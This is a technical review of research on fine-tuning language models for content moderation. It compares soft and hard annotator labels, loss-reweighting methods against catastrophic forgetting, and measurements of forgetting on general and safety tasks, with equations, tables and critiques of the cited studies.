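Muhumuza and colleagues replaced hard labels with soft ones when training BERT on HateXplain, and overall accuracy stayed at 69.1%. It went from 80.1% to 80.2% on posts that annotators agreed about and from 57.9% to 57.7% on posts they disagreed about, which suggests that hard labels were not the main cause of errors. But the model's confidence when it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive fell from 0.71 to 0.65.

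The researchers also gave BERT a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the predictions. Its confidence on those errors fell further, to 0.50, but its accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" was only 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for the hard-label model. They conclude that better training methods can't solve the problem and that dataset creators should change how they collect labels, for instance by asking for a rating of harm from 1 to 5. One dataset and one older model are limited evidence for such broad conclusions, but the results count against the idea that soft labels automatically improve decisions.

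Bazaid and Zubiaga got a similar result on the Arabic comments. Averaged over two encoders, macro-F1 was 0.765 with hard labels and 0.774 with soft ones, which is within the variation between runs. Soft labels reduced the average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes from 0.248 to 0.231, but the gap shrank only on contested comments and grew on unanimous ones. A model that learns to give less certain predictions may also do so on clear cases, which matters if the software sends every uncertain post to a human reviewer.

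Other researchers are more optimistic about keeping the individual votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains a model on the groups' labels, which gave better classification than training on majority votes. In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun, 2024), 36 survey participants compared the probabilities from two BERT models and generally found those from the model trained on vote shares more reasonable, though they judged only ten texts from each of two datasets.

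In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) argue that disputed texts look hard to learn only because majority labels hide part of the information. On the MD-Agreement dataset, a model trained on majority labels had lower data-map confidence on tweets with less annotator agreement (correlation 0.44). They then trained a second model to predict each annotator's own label. On tweets where the first model had given the majority label a probability below 0.5, the second was more confident in the minority's votes than in the majority's.

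This is weaker support than it seems. With only two classes, a probability below 0.5 for the majority's answer means a probability above 0.5 for the minority's. Anand and colleagues had therefore selected the tweets for which the old model already predicted the minority's answer, and any similar model would probably predict it too.

### Rewarding a match with the annotators' votes

Stronger evidence that the label format matters comes from reinforcement learning. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, had a language model write out a probability for each class and rewarded it for matching the annotators. With $\mathbf{p}$ for the annotators' vote shares and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ for the model's probabilities, the reward is

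$$r = \tilde{H}(\mathbf{p})\,\bigl[1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}, \mathbf{p})\bigr].$$

$D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds 1. $\tilde{H}$ is the entropy of the votes divided by its largest possible value, and is meant to prioritize ambiguous examples. On a yes-or-no question, it would be 0.97 for a three-to-two split, 0.72 for four to one, and 0 for a unanimous vote.

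The main test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 natural language inference examples, each labeled by 100 annotators. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B separately with this reward, with the same reward without the priority factor, and with a reward equal to the probability the model gave the majority label. Lower distances are better.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Distance from annotators |
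|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 60.3 | 0.473 | 0.375 |
| Majority label | 69.9 | 0.650 | 0.477 |
| Vote shares, no priority | 73.6 | 0.686 | 0.192 |
| Vote shares, priority to ambiguous examples | 76.8 | 0.758 | 0.181 |

Training on majority labels raised accuracy by almost ten points but moved the model further from the annotators than it was before training. This shift did not happen when the model trained on the same texts with vote shares as the target, so the damage came from the label format rather than the ambiguous texts.

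The evidence for giving ambiguous examples priority is weaker. Doing so added 3.2 points of accuracy, but the test set has only about 620 examples, so each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and Wu and colleagues ran each version once. On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, priority raised F1 from 0.544 to 0.589 but lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 60.0% and slightly increased the distance from the annotators' labels.

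The formula is also puzzling. Wu and colleagues trained with a version of GRPO that divides each answer's advantage over the group's average by the spread of the group's rewards. All the answers to one example share the same $\tilde{H}$, so multiplying their rewards by it scales the advantage and the spread equally and leaves the result almost unchanged. As written, the factor would remove unanimous examples from training and barely distinguish between the rest. With 100 annotators, few examples are likely to be unanimous. Either the researchers' code differs from the published equations, or much of the apparent benefit is chance.

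*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score. The supervised stage gives disputed labels less weight by multiplying the loss on the verdict by $C - 0.5 + 0.1$, where $C$ is the share of annotators in the majority. The weight is 0.6 for a unanimous tweet and 0.2 for a three-to-two tweet, so the majority label of the three-to-two tweet counts a third as much. The loss on the explanation gives disputed tweets more weight. A reinforcement learning stage then rewards the model for good explanations and for confidence that matches the annotators' votes.

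On MD-Agreement, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 81.8% with ordinary hard-label fine-tuning to 83.3%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 81.7% to 83.6%. For Llama, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares fell from 0.240 to 0.169. Because the method also adds explanations and a second stage of training, these gains can't be attributed to the weights alone. Hard-label training, which was harmful on ChaosNLI, brought both models closer to the annotators here than they had been zero-shot, when Llama's gap was 0.316.

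Wu and colleagues give disputed examples more influence when the target is the full vote, while Lu, Ji and colleagues give them less when the target is the majority's answer. The two methods are compatible because both treat a three-to-two vote as good evidence that people disagree but poor evidence of the right answer.

This gives developers who have already paid for labels on disputed posts a reason to change the label format before discarding any posts, since keeping the individual votes costs nothing extra. But all these experiments trained models on clear and disputed examples together. Testing whether majority labels caused Llama's smaller gain would require fine-tuning it again on the same 1,800 weak-agreement tweets with soft labels. If accuracy on unanimous tweets rose from 86.5% to about 89%, the level reached by training on unanimous tweets, the labels would be the likely cause.

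## Why hard examples change the model more than easy ones

Cross-entropy training corrects a model most strongly where the model gives the right answer a low probability. Hard examples therefore change the weights more than easy ones, and several research groups suspect that this causes much of the forgetting after fine-tuning. They have tested this by weakening the strong corrections and measuring what the model learns and forgets. Nearly all the tests involve long answers, such as worked solutions or code, so the results need some adapting before they apply to a one-word verdict on a post.

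### The pull of a single example

A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If $z$ is the score of the correct answer and $p$ its probability, the loss $L = -\ln p$ has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct answer's score is negative, so training raises that score. The size of the derivative is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and it measures how strongly the example pushes the score up. It never exceeds 1, even though the loss can grow without limit. It is 0.05 for a clear post where $p$ is 0.95, 0.5 for a post where the model is undecided, and 0.95 for a hard post where $p$ is 0.05. The hard post therefore pushes the score 19 times as strongly as the clear one, but less than twice as strongly as the undecided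 one.

In a batch of 90 such clear posts and 10 such hard ones, the clear posts have a combined pull of 4.5 and the hard ones 9.5, so a tenth of the posts supplies about two thirds of the total pull.

Most fine-tuning uses an optimiser such as AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so training on hard posts alone doesn't take enormous steps. The absence of clear posts matters more. When an update lowers the probability of the right answer on a clear post, that post's gradient grows and the next update partly reverses the drop, but only if the post is in the training data.

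*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard fine-tuning corrects the model as strongly for a wrong label as for an example containing something the model needs to learn.

### Similar posts with opposite labels

Suppose two almost identical jokes have opposite labels, and the model gives "offensive" the probability $p$ for both. The joke labeled "offensive" pulls the score for "offensive" up by $1-p$, and the other pulls it down by $p$. At $p = 0.5$ the pulls cancel. At $p = 0.9$ the upward pull is only 0.1 and the downward pull is 0.9, so the model becomes less confident. As with a soft label, the pulls of many similar jokes balance when $p$ equals the share labeled "offensive".

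Even when the pulls balance, the weights keep moving if the two jokes are in different batches, because one update moves them and a later one moves them roughly back. The model can lower its loss further only by telling the jokes apart, perhaps by a username or a spelling mistake. Until it does, each joke keeps a pull of about 0.5 in every epoch, long after the pull of a clear post has faded. Many epochs on contradictory labels could therefore move the weights far from their starting values while teaching the model nothing useful about new posts.

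Models don't always memorise hard examples. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on multiple-choice versions of their training examples. Across ten datasets, the models still failed on about 15% of the examples after the training loss had levelled off. The researchers identified five causes, including inconsistent labels and conflicts with what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

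### How an update reaches other texts

For a yes-or-no verdict, let $m$ be the lead of the correct answer's score over the wrong one's. After one small step of plain gradient descent on example $i$, with learning rate $\eta$, the lead on another text $j$ changes by about

$$\Delta m_j \approx \eta\,(1-p_i)\,\nabla m_i \cdot \nabla m_j,$$

where $\nabla m$ is the gradient of the lead with respect to the weights. The factor $1-p_i$ makes the effect larger when example $i$ is hard. The dot product at the end decides whether the effect helps or harms. It is positive if the two texts call for similar changes to the weights and negative if they call for opposite ones.

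A large correction can help or harm the model, depending on the skill. Learning that a sarcastic tweet is offensive may also help with plain insults, and Llama's accuracy on tweets with unanimous labels did rise slightly after training on disputed ones. Unrelated skills, such as writing code, are at greater risk because the model already performs them well, and an arbitrary change to something that works is more likely to harm it than improve it.

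### Divergence from the starting model

Distance travelled by the weights turns out to be a poor guide to forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a better one in how much the model's answers change on the new task. They measured this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

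where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the fine-tuned one, and $x$ a prompt from the new task. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. A developer can calculate it without knowing which other abilities are at risk.

The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning under many settings, and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

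In a smaller experiment that could be repeated many times, a small network that had learned to classify both digits and clothing was trained further to tell even digits from odd ones. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while three measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%.

In that experiment, any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The forgetting therefore came from labels far from the model's existing predictions, rather than from supervised training as such. A moderation team has less freedom to choose labels, because a yes-or-no question has only one correct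 answer.

The relationship is weaker in other data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. It estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, and noise in those estimates may have weakened the correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why a large divergence on one task disrupts others.

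### Favouring what the model already finds easy

If hard examples cause forgetting by pulling too strongly, reducing their influence should help. FLOW, a method that Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, multiplies the loss of each example by

$$w_i = e^{-\ell_i/\tau},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the starting model's loss on the example and $\tau$ is the median loss in the dataset. An example with the median loss gets a multiplier of 0.37, and one with five times the median gets 0.007. FLOW calculates the multipliers once, before training.

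The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 395,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Standard fine-tuning raised Llama 3.2 3B from 26.0% to 67.0% on grade-school word problems, but its average on tests of commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and programming fell from 48.9% to 37.9%. With FLOW, it reached 65.6% on the word problems and averaged 47.4% on the other tests. Gemma 2 2B reached 63.4% on the word problems with standard fine-tuning and 62.6% with FLOW. Its average on the other tests fell from 45.1% to 39.2% with standard fine-tuning, but only to 44.6% with FLOW. For both models, FLOW prevented most of the forgetting and only slightly reduced the gain in mathematics.

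The trade-off was less favourable in image recognition. A network fine-tuned on six image datasets averaged 91.8% accuracy on them with standard fine-tuning and 86.3% with FLOW. Its accuracy on the images it originally learned from was 79.0% before fine-tuning, 36.9% after standard fine-tuning and 76.1% after FLOW.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) left hard tokens out of the loss in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so their cut-off of 2.5 excluded tokens to which the starting model gave a probability below 0.4, about 20% to 24% of all tokens. They used LoRA to fine-tune instruction-tuned models on Python or competition mathematics, then tested them on other tasks, such as science questions and database queries. The table shows changes as a percentage of the starting model's score.

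| Model and training task | Trained task, standard | Trained task, masked | Other tasks, standard | Other tasks, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Python | −21.8 | 0.0 | −38.2 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | −22.8 | +7.8 | −36.7 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Python | −2.2 | +3.2 | −34.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −17.8 | +6.4 | −14.1 | −0.3 |

Masking low-probability tokens removed nearly all of the forgetting, which is good evidence that those tokens caused it. But standard fine-tuning made the models worse even at the task they trained on, so the supplied solutions must have suited them badly. Training the models on their own correct solutions also avoided most of the damage. Kordi and colleagues saw the same thing with competition mathematics. Many of the masked tokens were probably unfamiliar wording, which a one-word label doesn't have.

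### Smaller steps and adaptive multipliers

A developer can also weaken every correction at once by lowering the learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, compared this with several ways of treating hard tokens differently, including their own method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR). TALR uses the same formula as FLOW, but applies it to each token and recalculates the multipliers at every training step, so a token that starts out hard gains influence as the model learns to predict it. TALR sets a minimum multiplier so no token drops out completely.

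Three models with 3 to 4 billion weights were fine-tuned on medical calculations with written reasoning. The general score is the average score on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and programming. All figures are percentages, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Medical, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000001 | Medical, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
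| Standard | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth preserved 31 points of general ability and lowered the medical task score by 2.4 points. Neither FLOW nor TALR came close to that at the higher rate. At the lower rate, FLOW preserved no more general ability than standard training and learned less. Lowering the learning rate may therefore provide some of the benefit that other studies attribute to special treatment of hard examples.

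These learning rates are for full fine-tuning. LoRA averaged only 18.1% on the medical task at the lower rate and 26.6% at the higher one, probably because it usually needs a much higher rate. Li and colleagues, for example, used 0.0005 when fine-tuning with LoRA on mathematics.

The classification results are the most relevant to moderation. Lin and colleagues also trained models to judge how well a product matches a shopper's search, using four possible labels. The lower learning rate gave a clearly better balance when the training answers included written reasoning, but the higher rate did about as well when they contained only the label.

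The researchers explain this with a theoretical bound. If we tolerate a fixed amount of general damage, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the expected number of low-probability tokens per example. If written reasoning contains 25 such tokens and a bare label contains one, the bound allows steps five times as large for the label. The bound rests on simplifying assumptions, but it suggests that training on yes-or-no verdicts is relatively safe, even if many are hard.

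### When a confident model is contradicted

A token's probability alone doesn't show how confident the model was in a different token. A token with a probability of 0.05 might be one of 20 equally plausible options, or the model might have been almost certain of another one. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a confident conflict. In its example, the model expects "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron".

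When they masked only tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, forgetting almost disappeared. Their full method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), is gentler. It multiplies each token's loss by

$$\tilde{H}_t = \frac{H_t}{\ln 20},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point. The multiplier is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain and 1 when it considers all 20 tokens equally likely. The table shows average scores in per cent.

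| Model and training task | Trained task: start | Standard | EAFT | General: start | Standard | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
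| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

EAFT reduced the general loss in all five cases and never trailed standard fine-tuning by more than a point on the trained task. In three of the cases, standard training gained only about a point, so those results are weak evidence of whether EAFT slows learning. The 32-billion-weight model is a better test because it gained much more, 22.7 points with standard training and 21.7 with EAFT.

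Diao and colleagues also tested rules based on probability alone, and these did worse. After TALR, which reduces the influence of every low-probability token, the 32-billion-weight model scored 59.5% on mathematics and 79.9% on the general tests, both lower than after standard training. Lin and colleagues had found that TALR protected general abilities, so how well it prevents forgetting seems to depend on the model, the data or the settings.

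### Hard posts and ambiguous posts

On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives the correct answer a low probability is also confident in the wrong one. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.05, the wrong one has nearly all the rest. The next table shows the pull that remains on three posts after each method's multiplier is applied. It treats each verdict as a choice between two tokens, sets $\tau$ to the undecided post's loss (0.69), and scales EAFT's multiplier so that an even split gives 1.

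| Method | Clear post (0.95) | Undecided post (0.50) | Hard post (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| FLOW | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Masking below 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| EAFT | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

All three methods give the undecided post the strongest pull, which is reasonable if the aim is to stay close to the starting model. Raising the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.95 on the undecided post produces a KL divergence of 0.83, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.95 on the hard post produces 2.65. An undecided model also has no strong prediction to reverse. The theory therefore predicts less forgetting from training on posts the model finds ambiguous than on posts it confidently gets wrong.

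That prediction doesn't necessarily apply to posts that people disagree about. Before fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy on the tweets with weak annotator agreement, where the annotators split three to two, was 54.1%, and its mean squared error against their votes was 0.229. The error would have been 0.252 if Llama had given the same answer all five times for each tweet. The small difference implies that it gave mixed answers to at most about a fifth of these tweets. Llama was therefore fairly confident about most of them, yet its answer differed from the majority label on nearly half.

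So many of these tweets were hard for Llama rather than ambiguous. After training on them, it gave mixed answers much more often, but its accuracy on clear tweets didn't fall. The large training updates changed the model's confidence without damaging its ability to do the labeled task.

### What weaker corrections cost

Developers collect hard examples because the model gets them wrong. If these methods reduce the influence of every example that contradicts the model's predictions, the model may keep its old abilities because it fails to learn new ones.

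When Lin and colleagues fixed TALR's $\tau$ at 1, which makes each multiplier equal to the token's probability, one model scored only 21.7% on the medical task, compared with 58.3% when $\tau$ adapted to the data. When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the average mathematics score was 65.6%, compared with 69.3% for EAFT and 68.3% for the starting model. These differences are uncertain because two of the three tests in the average have only 30 questions each, but Diao and colleagues conclude that confident conflicts contain information the model needs.

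Li and colleagues compared several methods under the same conditions, using LoRA to train Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics or code. One method, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently assigns to that token.

| Training | Mathematics | General tests after mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 43.9 | 39.7 |
| Standard LoRA | 20.0 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| DFT | 34.7 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
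| TALR | 33.9 | 46.2 | 40.7 |
| EAFT | 19.8 | 48.4 | 42.1 |

DFT and TALR greatly improved mathematics scores but lost most of the gain on code. They also gave lower general scores than standard training, which had caused no general forgetting in this case. On a smaller model specialised in mathematics, TALR did better than standard training on code as well, so the drawbacks of these methods vary.

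Li and colleagues' alternative, SCALE, trains a LoRA adapter in the normal way, freezes it, and then corrects its effect by learning how strongly to apply it to each token. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SCALE reached 36.6% on mathematics and 47.3% on code, better than any other method in the table. However, the researchers chose the permitted range of strengths using results on the test benchmarks, which inflates these scores.

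In content moderation, FLOW could reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose the starting model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.9 for a group of similar jokes, but 60% of them are labeled "not offensive". Standard training has its lowest average loss when that probability is 0.40. If the median loss in the dataset is 0.69, FLOW multiplies the loss by 0.86 for the jokes labeled "offensive" and by 0.04 for the others. The loss is then lowest at 0.94, so the model becomes more confident that the jokes are offensive, although most are labeled "not offensive".

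This could matter for a model like Llama, which flagged too many tweets before training. Many of its hard examples must be harmless tweets, which it needs in order to learn to flag less. FLOW would give them almost no weight. EAFT would avoid this problem because its multiplier depends on the model's prediction and is the same for both labels. It would still slow the correction, and Diao and colleagues warn that their method can keep training from correcting a model's confident errors.

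Lowering the learning rate doesn't favour either label, so it is the safer option to try first on disputed posts. A developer can fine-tune at two or three rates and compare accuracy on clear and disputed posts, as well as performance on unrelated tasks. If the model still makes its old mistakes after training at the lowest rate, it has kept its earlier abilities mainly because it learned too little from the new examples.

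## What instruction-tuned models lose outside the trained task

Lu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models only on moderation, so their results don't show whether Llama became worse at anything else. Other researchers have measured such side effects, though mostly after training on answers longer than "yes" or "no". The reported losses range from almost nothing to about half of a model's knowledge. Some of that range comes from differences in how researchers measure loss. The prompt also affects the measured loss, because a fine-tuned model sometimes answers a question incorrectly even though it still has the answer stored.

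### Five writing tasks in a row

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on five writing tasks, one after another. The models learned to simplify text, reply sympathetically in a conversation, think up questions, explain how two sentences relate, and write headlines. After each task, the researchers tested them on MMLU, six reasoning tests and reading-comprehension questions from school exams. They measured forgetting as the average relative fall below the starting score $R_0$,

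$$FG = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{R_0 - R_m}{R_0},$$

where $R_m$ is the score after the $m$-th task. The table shows accuracies in per cent for BLOOMZ, a family of instruction-tuned models, before the first task and after the last.

| Weights (billions) | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 27.3 |
| 1.7 | 28.7 | 24.5 | 42.7 | 30.1 |
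| 3 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 31.4 |
| 7.1 | 33.1 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 33.1 |

On MMLU, $FG$ rose from 9.5% for the smallest model to 18.4% for the largest, and Luo and colleagues concluded that forgetting gets worse with size in this range. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and after fine-tuning every model scored close to that. The largest model had started 8.1 points above guessing and the smallest only 2.2, so the largest had more to lose. Luo and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the trend.

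The reading questions also have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the models stayed above that after fine-tuning. Of the points it had above 25, the smallest model lost 81%, the next two lost 71% and 73%, and the largest lost 66%. By this measure, the larger models forgot slightly less. The original finding reflects the models' starting scores more than how well large models retain their abilities.

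Alpaca is the 7-billion-weight LLaMA after instruction tuning on 52,000 examples. Over the five tasks, LLaMA fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, while Alpaca fell from 39.3% to 29.9%. On reading, LLaMA lost 13.7 points and Alpaca 6.9. The earlier instruction tuning seems to have protected Alpaca. LLaMA's scores dropped sharply during the first task, as one might expect of a model never trained on instructions. BLOOMZ showed no such benefit over BLOOM, its untuned version, but both ended near chance on MMLU, which left no room for a difference. Luo and colleagues also tested only one order of tasks.

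### Counting questions instead of averages

An average can hide losses as well as exaggerate them. A model that forgets 80 answers out of 1,000 and learns 80 others has the same accuracy as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* therefore follows each question separately. Its raw measure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards,

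$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{before}} = 1 \text{ and } a_i^{\text{after}} = 0\},$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers count flips in the other direction too, as gains.

Some of these flips are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. For every lucky guess there are then $k-1$ unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy $a$ has guessed correctly on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. The researchers multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result:

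$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\ 0\right).$$

Take a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, with no wrong answer becoming right. Raw forgetting is 10%. Lucky guesses made up 6.7% of the questions before training, and 30% of those is 2%, so corrected forgetting is 8%. (The researchers put it at about 6%, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

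The correction is probably too small. If a model had to guess the answer to a question before training, it often has to guess again afterwards, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time, not 30%. That would make the chance flips in this example 5% rather than 2%. The model INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of the remaining noise. The researchers suspect that its training left it largely unchanged, yet it "forgot" 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Differences of about a point on this measure therefore mean little.

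The study tests nearly 30 combinations of released models and training methods on 12 public benchmarks. The next table shows corrected forgetting, as a percentage of questions, after developers instruction-tuned a base model.

| Category | Qwen2.5 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Culture | 11.7 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 25.3 |
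| Logic | 10.9 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 15.3 | 20.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| All categories | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

The models gained about as much as they lost. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, forgot 8.0% of the questions and gained 8.9%, so an overall average would have shown a slight improvement. In mathematics, every model in the table gained between 16% and 19%.

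The researchers' conclusion that forgetting declines as models grow holds for total forgetting and for logic and common sense, but not for knowledge. Knowledge losses in the four Qwen models were 6.8%, 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3%. In the Coder versions of the same models, which had extra training on code before instruction tuning, knowledge loss rose from 12.6% at 3 billion weights to 17.6% at 32 billion, while total forgetting fell from 13.0% to 8.4%.

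Forgetting rose with size in the Coder models because the larger ones had more knowledge to lose. Each Coder model lost between 22% and 26% of the knowledge questions it had truly known. The general models lost 14%, 26%, 30% and 22%, so larger size did not reduce the share of knowledge lost.

However, the category names are broader than the tests they cover. "Knowledge" consists of two sections of MMLU, a story-comprehension test and a set of object-counting puzzles. "Culture" consists of one test about sports and another about film recommendations. The largest losses in the table thus come from a handful of small tests, and a different choice of tests could easily give different results.

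The prompts also differed. The base models were shown worked examples to teach them the answer format, but the instruction-tuned models were not, so the measured change includes any effect of the different prompts. When the researchers gave code-trained models a chat-style prompt without examples, forgetting appeared much greater, mostly because the models surrounded their answers with code.

### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

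A team that builds a moderation classifier usually starts with a model that someone else has already instruction-tuned, which is the point where the previous table ends. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* reports separately on instruction-tuned models that developers had trained further on written-out reasoning.

| Model after further training | Training data | Forgotten (%) | Gained (%) |
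|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 7B | Small set | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| s1.1, 14B | Small set | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| s1.1, 32B | Small set | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| LIMO, 32B | Small set | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | Large set, mixed domains | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| OpenThinker, 7B | Large set, mixed domains | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenThinker2, 32B | Large set, mixed domains | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | Large set, code | 17.7 | 6.7 |
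| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 14B | Large set, code | 14.9 | 5.8 |

Models trained on small datasets lost little, and all of them gained more than they lost. With large datasets, the breadth of the data seems to matter. Among models with 7 billion parameters, the one trained only on code stopped answering 17.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.4% and 12.6% for those trained on mixed data. But these models came from different developers and differ in many ways besides breadth, and the researchers found no single factor that explained the results.

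The highest figure in this part of the study is 28.8%, for a mathematics model called OpenMath2, but it probably doesn't belong here. The model's starting scores match those of the base version of Llama 3.1 in every category the two tables share, so the comparison seems to start from a base model rather than an instruction-tuned one.

A moderation run on 1,800 tweets is similar in size to the small sets but narrower in content than even the code data. *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of narrow training that hurt the same task in another domain. Gill and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small BERT-type model with 149 million weights, to decide whether two questions are duplicates. After six epochs on Quora questions, precision (the share of pairs labelled duplicates that really were)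 rose by 22% on Quora but fell by 8% on medical questions. After one epoch with a tight limit on the size of each update, precision on the medical questions rose by 4%.

Gill and colleagues' training method is relevant here because it computes the loss only on the hardest pairs in each batch, which are duplicates that the model places far apart and different questions that it places close together. Training on these pairs evidently didn't always harm the other domain. It did so only when they trained for longer and with larger steps, and since they changed both at once, it's unclear which mattered. The medical test has only 610 pairs, so the 4% gain is less certain than the 8% loss.

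### Losses on safety tasks

Average scores on general tests are a poor measure of the abilities a moderation team cares about most. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on one safety task and then on one test of general ability, or in the opposite order. Each task had 2,261 examples. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on the safety task fell during the later training.

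| Safety task, learned first | Then science questions (ARC) | Then CommonsenseQA | Then CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or not toxic (ToxiGen) | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| Questions that test for social bias (BBQ) | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| Replies to criticism of unsafe remarks | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

Safety scores fell by an average of 17.9 points after later general training, while general scores fell by an average of 3.8 points after later safety training. Safety scores had more room to fall, since they started between 91% and 99% and general scores started between about 61% and 77%, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap.

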